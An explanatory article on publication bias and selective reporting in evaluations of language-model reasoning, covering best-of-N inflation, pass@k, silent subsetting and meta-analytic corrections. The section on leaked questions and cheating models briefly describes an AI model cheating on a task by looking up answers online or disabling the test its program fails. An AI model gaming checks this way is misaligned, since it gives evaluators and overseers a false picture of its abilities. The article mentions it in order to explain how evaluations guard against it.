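# The file-drawer problem in research on language-model reasoning, and whether registration would correct it

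## What the file-drawer problem is

The file-drawer problem is the bias in a field's published record that arises when researchers publish the studies that worked and leave the others in a drawer. The average of the published results is then too high. Psychologists and statisticians first described the problem in experiments on people. It applies just as well to research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in particular to claims about how well these models reason, such as how often they prove a theorem or repair a faulty program. A team can test a model many times and in many ways, then report the best result.

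Theodore Sterling raised the problem in 1959, in a paper on significance tests and publication decisions. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named it in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979), which described an extreme case. When there is no effect to find, a significance test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm in one study out of twenty. Suppose that every hypothesis in a field is false and that journals print only significant results. The journals then contain the 5% of studies that were false alarms, while the other 95% sit unpublished in file drawers. Rosenthal conceded that nobody can tell how many studies are in the drawers, so he proposed bounding the damage by calculating how many unseen null results (results showing no significant effect) it would take to overturn a finding.

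### How selection moves an average

Most fields are less extreme than that, so take a milder case. Each study produces an estimate *x* of a true effect *θ*, right on average but subject to chance. Let *w(x)* be the probability that researchers publish a study with estimate *x*. The average of the published estimates is then

$$E[x \mid \text{published}] = \theta + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\,w(x))}{E[w(x)]}$$

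The covariance in the numerator measures how strongly the chance of publication rises with the result, and the denominator is the share of studies that are published. If researchers published at random, the covariance would be zero and the published average would be unbiased, even if nine studies out of ten stayed unpublished. Unpublished studies bias the average only when the decision to publish depends on the result.

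Suppose a new way of wording questions truly raises a model's score by 2 points, and each study measures the gain with a standard error of 2 points (the typical size of the error due to chance). A measured gain must then exceed about 3.9 points to be statistically significant. Around 17 studies in 100 would find a significant gain, and those gains would average 5 points, even if every study reported its data honestly. If the true gain were zero, the few studies that found a significant gain by luck would report an average of 4.7 points. If only significant results are published, readers see a gain of about 5 points in both cases, and they could distinguish a modestly useful method from a useless one only if they knew how many teams had tried it.

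Those two cases match two distortions that Sterling, Rosenbaum and Weinkam described in 1995: researchers repeat tests of false hypotheses, and they don't publish the smaller outcomes from tests of true ones. They added that an investigator who tests one false hypothesis has a 5% risk of a false alarm, while a reader who sees only the significant results for that hypothesis sees only false alarms. They also reported that the practices behind the bias had not changed in 30 years.

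### A drawer that researchers could open

Unpublished studies are hard to count because they are usually out of sight. Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) avoids this problem by keeping an archive of every study it has run, whether or not the results were published. The programme, which the US National Science Foundation funds, runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. A typical experiment shows different wordings of a question to different people and compares their answers.

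Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, tracked 221 of these studies, conducted from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers and, when they found no trace of a study, wrote to its authors. They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if they supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

| Result | Studies run | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
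|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| Null | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 |

Researchers published 62% of the strong results and 21% of the null ones. This raised the ratio of strong to null results from about two to one among the studies run to between five and six to one in the journals.

Editors had little to do with the missing null results. Once a paper was written, its chance of publication was much the same whatever it had found: 10 of 17 papers with null results were published, against 56 of 87 with strong results. The loss came earlier, when authors did not write up their null results. Twenty-six of them explained why in some detail. Fifteen thought null results had no prospect of publication, nine had moved on to other projects, and two had published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to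 recruit. Readers of those two papers could not have known that a study with a nationally representative sample had already failed to support the same idea.

Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, followed later TESS projects and concluded that the problem persists but has become substantially smaller. Their 2023 working paper, *Knowledge Production Processes*, gives counts for 107 funded studies proposed between 2012 and 2018. Researchers published 75% of the significant results and 46% of the others. They did not write up 8% of the significant results and 28% of the others. Journals accepted 82% of the submitted papers with significant results and 81% of the other submissions.

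Some of this improvement may come from a change in how results were categorized. Franco and colleagues sorted results into strong, mixed and null, while the later survey asked only whether the result for the main hypothesis was significant. Counting the 82 mixed studies from the earlier period as null reduces that period's publication gap from 41 points to 23, and the share of null results that nobody wrote up from 65% to 32%, close to the later figure. Counting them as strong reduces the gap to 35 points and leaves the share at 65%.

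TESS is also a favourable sample, because its reviewers check beforehand that each study is large enough to test its hypothesis. Daniele Fanelli, who studies publication bias, told Nature that the figures very likely understate the problem elsewhere (*Social Sciences Suffer from Severe Publication Bias*, reprinted in Scientific American, 2014). For *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to read about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of the articles that used statistics had abstracts reporting only null findings. They estimate that a significant result is ten to a hundred times as likely as a null one to enter the published record, compared with three times in the TESS counts. Their estimate depends on a model of publication, whereas the TESS figure comes from a complete list of studies. Part of the difference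 may also arise because abstracts leave out some null results, and a study with one significant result among several null ones does not count as null-only.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. A seed is a number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed should reproduce the same draws.

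In practice, even temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The outputs differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. The experiment did not test correctness, but in a long derivation a different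 word early on can lead to a different argument.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a run is one execution of a model on a task or on the whole set. The harness is the code around the model that feeds it the tasks, gives it tools such as a web browser, and collects its answers. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Testing an agent means testing "the harness and the model working together," according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026). A configuration consists of the prompt, the model version, the sampling settings, the tools and the rule for extracting the answer. A published score applies to a configuration, though headlines usually attribute it to the model alone.

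### What can go unreported

The null results in the TESS archive were whole studies that nobody wrote up, and the same thing happens in research on language models. For example, one group tests whether asking a model to check its own work improves its mathematics, finds no gain, and moves on without publishing, while another group finds a gain and publishes it.

Published studies can also leave out configurations that were tried. A team may try twenty prompts and report only the best score. Similar omissions occur in social science. PoliSciData's *Survey Experiments Often Omit Conditions and Outcomes, Inflating False Positives* reports that published TESS papers often omit experimental conditions and outcomes that appear in the questionnaires. Trying many prompts is not an abuse in itself, because a badly worded prompt can hide what a model is able to do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language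 Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to adjust their settings on one part of the tasks and take the final score from another part that they have not looked at. They should also record which settings they tried and which they discarded. Such advice is recent. The US standards agency NIST, which sought comments in 2026 on its own draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

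Even with the configuration fixed, a team can choose among runs. It might run the same test five times, score between 61% and 68%, and report the 68%. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a paper on training models without exposing private data, uses the term *seed hacking* for the similar practice of picking the few random seeds with which a new method happens to beat the old one. If seeds are picked at random, a test at the 5% significance level should produce a false winner between two equally good methods about 50 times in 1,000. That rate no longer holds once a researcher picks the seeds after seeing the scores.

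Finally, a paper can leave out some of the models or problems. A team might test its method on six models, find that it helps two of them, and write about only those two. Or it might run 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and report the score under the benchmark's name. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) calls this "silent subsetting" and suggests a plausible motive, since a full run of an agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model.

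These choices multiply, so ten prompts, five seeds and four models make 200 runs, and a paper may report only one number from them. A TESS experiment required a peer-reviewed proposal and a national survey, whereas a model can answer a hundred short questions in minutes. Much of what goes unreported in language-model research is therefore probably from studies that were published, and a list of studies like the TESS archive would not reveal it.

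### Existence claims and rate claims

Whether hidden failures matter depends on the type of claim. An existence claim is that a model did something at least once, while a rate claim is about how often a model succeeds under stated conditions. Anthropic makes nearly the same distinction for software agents, between "Can we do this at all?" and whether the agent can still do it reliably.

A problem in algebra shows the difference. It asks for a proof that a group generated by two elements, *x* and *y*, contains only one element if *xy² = y³x* and *yx² = x³y*. Suppose somebody gives the problem to a model 50 times, gets one correct proof, and publishes it without mentioning the 49 failures. Anyone can check the proof line by line, and the failures don't affect its validity, so the existence claim holds. But a reader who concludes that the model reliably solves such problems has mistaken a 2%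 success rate for one near 100%.

An existence claim withstands hidden failures only if chance was very unlikely to produce the success. Blind guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question succeeds one time in four, so a single right answer picked from many attempts, with the failures left unreported, provides no evidence for the claim.

The algebra problem is a real one, and failures on it need the same care as successes. In *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, Frieder and Hart (2025) gave it to 16 leading models of that summer, all since superseded, with one attempt each. None produced a correct proof. Single attempts cannot show that a model is incapable, because if each model had had a 10% chance, all 16 would still have failed about one time in five. They do provide some evidence about reliability. If even eight of the models had been able to solve the problem more often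 than not, the chance of all eight failing would have been below 1 in 256. Frieder and Hart were interested in reliability because they took the view of an ordinary user who asks once. Their main result is itself an existence claim, that there is a problem on which all these models failed. It would be true however many other problems the models had solved, so it doesn't show how common such problems are.

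Frieder and Hart also complain that announcements of strong results often leave unclear whether a score counts single attempts or is a pass@k score, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. They ask for preregistered evaluations, with conditions such as time limits set in advance.

### Leaked questions and cheating models

Two other faults inflate scores and are easily confused with selective reporting. One is contamination, in which test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, so the model scores higher than it would on unseen questions. The other is cheating on the task, as when a model looks up the answers online or disables the test that its program fails. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators keep questions or answers private to limit contamination, and that they cut off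 internet access and scan records of what the model did to limit cheating.

Neither remedy prevents selective reporting, because a team can run a private test in a sealed environment twenty times and publish only the best score. A complete list of runs would not fix contamination or cheating either, since a model that has memorised the answers will do well in every run. Contamination and cheating can also undermine an existence claim, which hidden failures mostly cannot. A copied proof is still correct, but it is poor evidence of reasoning. To guard against this, Frieder and Hart told the models that could search the web not to do so. The solution to Tsumura's problem had been online since 2017 and was probably in the training data of all sixteen models, but they still failed.

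## How picking the best attempt raises a score

Take a test of 30 questions, the length of AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition that many papers use as a benchmark. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. Its true score is 50%, but a single run will usually land somewhat above or below that. A question counts 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, so the standard error of one run's score is

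$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises researchers to print the standard error next to every score they report.

Now suppose a team runs the test ten times and reports the best score. If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), each one equals the true score plus the standard error times a random draw *Z* with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reported score is then too high by the standard error times the largest of the ten draws. Write Φ(*z*) for the chance that one draw falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) for the height of the bell curve there. All *N* draws fall below *z* with probability Φ(*z*)^*N*. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest draw, whose mean is

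$$\kappa_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, N\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{N-1}\, dz$$

For ten runs, κ is 1.54. The best run will score 64% on average, which is 14 points too high, even though every answer is reported correctly.

| Runs tried | κ (standard errors) | Inflation on the 30-question test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 14 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 17 |
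| 100 | 2.51 | 23 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 25 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of runs. Going from 10 runs to 100 adds 9 points, and another 100 runs add only 2 more. The inflation is also proportional to the standard error, so a test with four times as many questions would halve every figure in the last column.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. A manager who picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the original example, in which three options are equally good and the one with the highest estimate is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, as in the table.

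### Rerunning the same questions

The 14-point figure depends on the model having a 50% chance of solving each question. Suppose instead that the model always solves ten of the questions, never solves another ten, and solves the remaining ten half the time. Its true score is still 50%, and the formula still gives a standard error of 9 points. But only ten results can change from run to run, so the standard deviation between runs is √(10 × 0.25)/30, or 5.3 points. The best of ten runs is then about 8 points too high.

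The standard deviation of 9 points describes how much the score would vary if each run used 30 new questions from the same source, and the one of 5.3 points describes reruns of the same 30. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part due to which questions are on the test and a part due to the model answering the same question differently each time. In this example the parts are 1/6 and 1/12 per question, which add up to the 1/4 in the formula. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. A team that picks its highest-scoring rerun benefits only from prediction noise, because the questions stay the same.

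Real tests probably fall between the two examples. Miller works through a case in which difficulty varies evenly from questions the model never solves to questions it always solves. In that case, answer sampling makes up two thirds of the variance, and the best of ten runs is about 11 points too high. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, though independent answers to 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation of more than 9 points.

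### Choosing among prompts that really differ

So far every attempt was equally good and only luck separated them. Prompts do differ in quality, so the winner of a comparison has usually earned part of its lead. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts whose true scores have a standard deviation *s* of 3 points, and measures each with noise *e* of 5 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(9 + 25), or 5.8 points, and the best of 20 should look 1.87 × 5.8 = 10.9 points better than the average prompt. The real part of that lead is

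$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\times 10.9 = \frac{9}{34}\times 10.9 \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

and the other 8 points are luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive this result for language models that rewrite their own instructions. They point out that animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much of a prize parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

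Trying the 20 prompts was still worthwhile, because the one the team chose is probably better than average. The best of the 20 is really about 5.6 points above average. The team's real gain is half of that lead, and its reported gain is twice that lead. Reducing the noise to 2.5 points would help the team choose a better prompt, though the winner would look less impressive. It would appear 7.3 points better than average, and 4.3 of those points would be real. The expected disappointment also shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

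The best attempt tends to score lower when rerun because the luck that helped it win is unlikely to repeat. On a second test, the winning prompt should score 2.9 points above average, down from 10.9, even though neither the prompt nor the model has changed. If a paper reports the best of ten equally good runs, an eleventh such run has at most a 1 in 11 chance of beating that score, because it is no likelier than the others to be the best of the eleven. Researchers should therefore expect a lower score when they replicate a result selected this way, even if nobody made a mistake.

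Rerunning the same questions may not reveal all of the luck, because a prompt can also happen to suit the questions on the test. Suppose the 5 points of noise consist of 4 points from answer sampling and 3 from the choice of questions (the squares add, so 16 + 9 = 25). The winner would still lead by 5.8 points on a rerun of the same questions, but by only 2.9 on new ones.

Hu and Tang measured this effect in small Qwen models. The models wrote four new versions of their instructions at a time and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a selection set. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 questions outside the selection set. The reported score was 13 to 20 points too high when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. These figures reflect up to 20 rounds of selection on the same questions, so a single choice among four candidates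 would inflate the score less.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied automatic prompt search on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Across eleven models, the winning prompt scored on average 1 to 3 points higher than a rule that mixes the shortlisted prompts in nearly equal parts. Some of that gap is the winner's real lead over the other prompts. When they picked the winner on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half, its average score was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than on the questions used to pick it, so selection probably inflated the score by less than one point.

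### When scores are not normal or not independent

The calculations above assume that errors are normally distributed and independent across attempts, and that the team fixed the number of attempts beforehand.

Assuming that scores are normally distributed causes little error in the middle of the scale. On the coin-toss test, an exact count of the possible scores gives an inflation of 13.95 points, compared with 14.05 from the normal formula. The formula fails near the top of the scale, where it gives a best-of-ten score of 101% for a model with a true score of 95%. The exact answer is 99.7%. A few very bad prompts can also cause errors by widening the spread of true scores, which makes the formula overestimate the winner's true score. Hu and Tang found this in their data, where between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real when 16 questions were used for selection.

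Errors that all attempts share don't add to the inflation, because they shift every score equally. If the errors of any two attempts have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the test with ten easy and ten impossible questions, reruns share two thirds of the variance, so the inflation is 9.1 × √(1/3), which gives the 5.3 points found earlier.

Public leaderboards show how much picking the best attempt can raise a score. SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 software-repair tasks. In early 2026 it had 173 entries, and the top score was 79.2%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. If all the entries had been equally good and their results independent, the top score would have been about 5 points too high. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that it was 0.9 points too high. Their estimate is lower because most entries were too weak to have any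 chance of coming first, and the strong ones tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the entries on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full set. This method allows for any pattern of correlation between entries.

Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the only two above 3 points came from benchmarks with 50 tasks. Even 0.9 points is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. The estimates cover only selection among published entries. They leave out attempts that a team discarded before submitting, such as the private variants on Chatbot Arena that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes.

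Questions can depend on each other too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error for one model on DROP was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 that the usual formula gave. When two models do well on different passages, the usual formula therefore understates how large a gap luck could produce between their scores.

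Teams also don't always decide in advance how many runs to do. The 50% model has an 18% chance of scoring 60% or more on any one run of the coin-toss test. A team that stops at the first such score will need five or six runs on average, and may sincerely regard the earlier ones as practice.

### Publishing only significant gains

Selection by statistical significance works across a whole field, even if each team tests its method once. In the earlier example, with a true gain of 2 points and a standard error of 2, the average significant gain was 5 points. Now let the standard error be 5 points, roughly what a team gets when it compares two systems that score near 50% on separate sets of 200 questions. A significant gain must then exceed 1.96 × 5 = 9.8 points, so every published estimate is almost five times the truth or more. For a true gain θ and standard error σ, the average significant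 gain is

$$E[x \mid x > 1.96\,\sigma] = \theta + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(1.96-\theta/\sigma)}{1-\Phi(1.96-\theta/\sigma)} = 2 + 5\times\frac{0.118}{0.059} \approx 12$$

Only 6 studies in 100 would find a significant gain. Another 1 in 100 would find a significant loss, so about 13% of significant results would point in the wrong direction.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call a wrong direction a Type S error (S for sign) and an exaggerated size a Type M error (M for magnitude). The exaggeration ratio, the average significant estimate divided by the true effect, is about 6 in this example. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that this ratio falls as a study's power (its chance of getting a significant result) rises, and that when power is below 50%, confidence intervals around significant results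 miss the true effect too often. In this example, a 95% interval around a significant result contains the true gain only half the time. For clinical trials, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the median power at 13%, and at that power a significant result exaggerates the effect 2.9 times on average.

Low statistical power was common in language research before chatbots. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined papers that claimed to beat the best previous system on standard benchmarks. On WNLI, a test with 147 questions, a true improvement had to be about 5.3 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, while the average claimed improvement was 1.7 points. Comparisons on larger test sets had more power, but the paper estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had enough.

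Most of those papers reported no significance test, so significance cannot have been the condition for publication. More likely, the new method only had to beat the old one by some margin, however small. If the true gain is 2 points and the standard error is 5, the average published gain under that rule is 4.8 points. The average is 12 points if significance is required, because the modest estimates are then left out.

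### pass@1 and pass@k

Some published scores openly count the best of several attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Pass@*k* is the average of this chance over all problems on a test, and pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the usual way of estimating it. They generate *n* attempts at each problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the *c* correct ones. The estimate for that problem is

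$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct attempt. Suppose 2 attempts out of 10 are correct. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 56 contain no correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − *p*)^5 gives 67%. This shortcut gives too low an estimate on average, because overestimating *p* raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

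Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. A reader who mistakes 70.2% for the ordinary success rate will think the model more than twice as reliable as it was. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct program among 100 candidates. A further-trained version solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used the test programs to choose from 100 attempts. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, without using the test programs, it solved 44.5%.

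Reporting pass@10 raises a score more than reporting the best of ten runs, because pass@10 takes the best attempt at each question separately. The two 30-question tests described earlier show the difference.

| Test | One run | Best of ten runs | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model solves every question half the time | 50% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Ten always solved, ten half the time, ten never | 50% | 58% | 66.6% |

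As *k* grows, pass@*k* approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving, including by a lucky guess. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers among them. A Qwen model solved every one at least once when given 8,192 attempts at each. Guessing at random among the 30 answers would give a pass@100 of 97%. Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts. Across five sets of mathematics questions, the same model solved 15% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1% in at least four fifths.

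*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that training can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. This may happen when a model learns to repeat its most reliable methods and no longer finds unusual solutions by chance. The paper therefore recommends reporting the whole curve from 1 attempt to 256, since a team could otherwise report only the *k* that favours its method.

### Five solutions out of how many?

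A pass@*k* score includes the number of attempts allowed, but announcements of individual successes often omit it. Suppose a company announces that its model has solved five open problems in mathematics. The success rate is 100% if the model tried 5 problems, 10% if it tried 50, and 0.1% if it tried 5,000.

The five solutions cannot show which of these is right. With *N* problems tried and a success rate *p*, the chance of exactly five solutions is

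$$P(5) = \binom{N}{5}\, p^5 (1-p)^{N-5}$$

A model that solves half of such problems has a 25% chance of getting exactly five out of ten. The chance is 18% both for a model that solves 1% to get exactly five out of 500 and for one that solves 0.1% to get exactly five out of 5,000. If the model tried *N* problems, the rate that best fits the announcement is 5/*N*. A reader who isn't told *N* can conclude only that the rate is above zero.

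Comparing companies by the number of solutions they announce can mislead unless they also report how many problems they tried. Suppose one company tries 500 problems and announces five solutions, while another tries 20 of similar difficulty and announces two. The first has more solutions but a success rate of only 1%, compared with 10% for the second.

If the first company had said it tried 200 problems, readers could estimate a success rate of 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 6%. They would still need to know how many attempts the model made at each problem, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts.

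## How meta-analysts look for missing studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies of one question into a single estimate. Each study contributes an effect *x*, such as a gain in test points, and a standard error *SE*. The usual estimate is an average that weights each study by 1/*SE*², so precise studies count for more. This fixed-effect average treats all the studies as measurements of the same true effect. A random-effects meta-analysis lets the true effect vary between studies, estimates that variation (heterogeneity), and spreads the weights more evenly. Neither average accounts for unpublished studies. For more than forty years, statisticians have tried to use the published studies alone to work out what is missing.

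### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

Rosenthal's bound starts from each study's *z* score, which is its effect divided by its standard error. Adding up the *z* scores of *k* studies and dividing by √*k* gives a combined score. If no study has a real effect, that score exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. Now add *N* hidden studies whose *z* scores average zero. The sum stays the same, but the divisor grows to √(*k* + *N*). The fail-safe number is the *N* at which the combined score falls to 1.645:

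$$N = \frac{\left(\sum z_i\right)^2}{1.645^2} - k$$

If ten studies each have *z* = 1.5, none is significant alone, but their combined score is 15/√10, or about 4.7. The formula gives *N* = 225/2.706 − 10, or about 73 hidden null studies. Rosenthal suggested that a finding was safe if *N* exceeded 5*k* + 10, which is 60 here, so this one passes. Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, cite reviews that found the method in 22% of meta-analyses in psychology and 30% in ecology.

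The weak point of Rosenthal's formula is its assumption that hidden studies average zero. If studies are hidden because their scores are too low, they will average less than that. Scargle (1999) showed this in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* for 1,000 studies in Rosenthal's extreme case, where every hypothesis is false. The 50 published scores, all above 1.645, average 2.06, and the 950 hidden ones average −0.11. Rosenthal's formula gives about 3,900 as the number of hidden studies needed to overturn the finding, but the 950 already bring the overall average to zero. Iyengar and Greenhouse's 1988 formula uses the negative average and puts the number at about 570.

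In the ten-study example, the fail-safe number drops from 73 to about 36 if the hidden scores average −0.11. If each hidden study has *z* = −1.5, the opposite of the published scores, six are enough to make the combined result nonsignificant. Fragkos and colleagues also point out that even a correct count shows only whether the combined result stays significant, not how large the effect would be with the missing studies included.

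### The funnel plot and Egger's test

A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis, the most precise studies at the top. If all the studies measure one true effect and researchers publish every study, the precise studies cluster near that effect and the imprecise ones below them scatter widely to both sides, so the dots form an upside-down funnel.

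Selection by significance empties the bottom left corner of a funnel plot, where small studies with low or negative results would otherwise appear. If the true gain is 2 points, a study with a standard error of 1 point has an even chance of reaching significance, while one with a standard error of 4 points has a 7% chance. Most small studies therefore go unpublished, and the few that are published sit far to the right of the plot.

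Here are seven invented studies of a tutoring programme.

| Study | Gain (points) | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.0 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| F | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| G | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |

The studies' fixed-effect average gain is 2.8 points. The two least precise studies, F and G, found the largest gains, and no small study on the left of the funnel plot balances them.

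Judging a plot by eye is unreliable, so Egger and colleagues proposed a test in 1997. It fits a straight line to the effects,

$$x_i = b_0 + b_1\,SE_i + \text{error}$$

with the same weights as the average. In a symmetrical funnel the slope *b*₁ should be near zero. In the tutoring data the gain rises by 2.5 points for every extra point of standard error, but that slope has a standard error of 1.1, and the *p* value (the chance of a slope at least this steep in either direction if the true slope were zero) is about 0.07. The test misses the usual 5% mark on data that look plainly lopsided, because seven studies are too few to pin down a slope.

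### Trim-and-fill, step by step

Duval and Tweedie (2000) devised a procedure that estimates how many studies are missing and then adds estimated results for them. The simulation study *Assessment of regression-based methods to adjust for publication bias* (2009) calls it probably the most popular way to examine how publication bias affects a combined estimate.

Start from the average of all *n* studies. Rank the studies by their distance from it, ignoring direction, with rank 1 for the nearest. Then let *T* be the sum of the ranks of the studies above the average. In a symmetrical funnel *T* should be about *n*(*n* + 1)/4, half of the total. The estimator called L₀ turns any excess into a number of missing studies:

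$$L_0 = \frac{4T - n(n+1)}{2n-1}$$

The analyst rounds L₀ to a whole number, removes that many studies from the right-hand end, and recomputes the average from the rest. The analyst then recalculates L₀ using the distances of all *n* studies from the new average, and repeats the process until the number of studies to remove stops changing. This takes three passes for the tutoring data.

| Pass | Average | Ranks of studies above it | *T* | L₀ | Studies to trim |
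|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | B 1, D 3, E 5, F 6, G 7 | 22 | 2.46 | F, G |
| 2 | 2.45 | B 1, D 4, E 5, F 6, G 7 | 23 | 2.77 | E, F, G |
| 3 | 2.10 | B 1, D 4, E 5, F 6, G 7 | 23 | 2.77 | E, F, G |

After trimming, the procedure returns E, F and G to the data and adds a mirror image of each on the other side of 2.1, with the same standard error. The mirror images of the gains of 6, 9 and 12 are −1.8, −4.8 and −7.8. The ten studies, seven real and three invented, average 2.1 points, a quarter less than the original 2.8. Because the procedure treats the three invented studies as data, it also reduces the standard error of the average from 0.59 to 0.55.

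The procedure assumes that the complete funnel would be symmetrical and that the missing studies are the ones with the lowest effects. Selection by significance violates the second assumption, because it would hide a small study with a gain of 5 points as readily as one with a loss of 5. Duval and Tweedie also offered two other estimators, R₀ and Q₀, and the choice of estimator can change the result. In *Occupational pesticide exposure increases risk of acute myeloid leukemia*, a meta-analysis of case-control studies, L₀ and Q₀ both added studies, R₀ added none, and Egger's test found no asymmetry (*p* = 0.95). *Montessori education's impact on academic and nonacademic outcomes* (2023) quotes the advice that reviewers should treat the adjusted figure as a sensitivity check, not as a better estimate of the effect.

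### Selection models, p-curve and PET-PEESE

Selection models describe the filter itself. The simplest version in common use estimates three quantities: the average effect *μ*, the heterogeneity *τ*, and the chance *ω* that a nonsignificant result is published relative to a significant one. In the TESS archive *ω* was about one third. If *P* is a study's chance of getting a significant result, the probability density of a published effect is

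$$f(x \mid \text{published}) = \frac{w(x)\,f(x)}{P + \omega\,(1-P)}$$

where *f*(*x*) is the normal curve that the results would follow without selection, and *w*(*x*) is 1 for significant results and *ω* for the others. A computer then finds the values that make the published results most probable. With *τ* fixed at zero, the tutoring data give an average gain of 1.1 points and an *ω* of 0.04, which means that about 24 out of 25 nonsignificant results are missing. The assumptions are that true effects follow a bell curve and that the chance of publication changes only at the significance threshold. A result with *p* = 0.06 has the same chance as one with *p* = 0.9.

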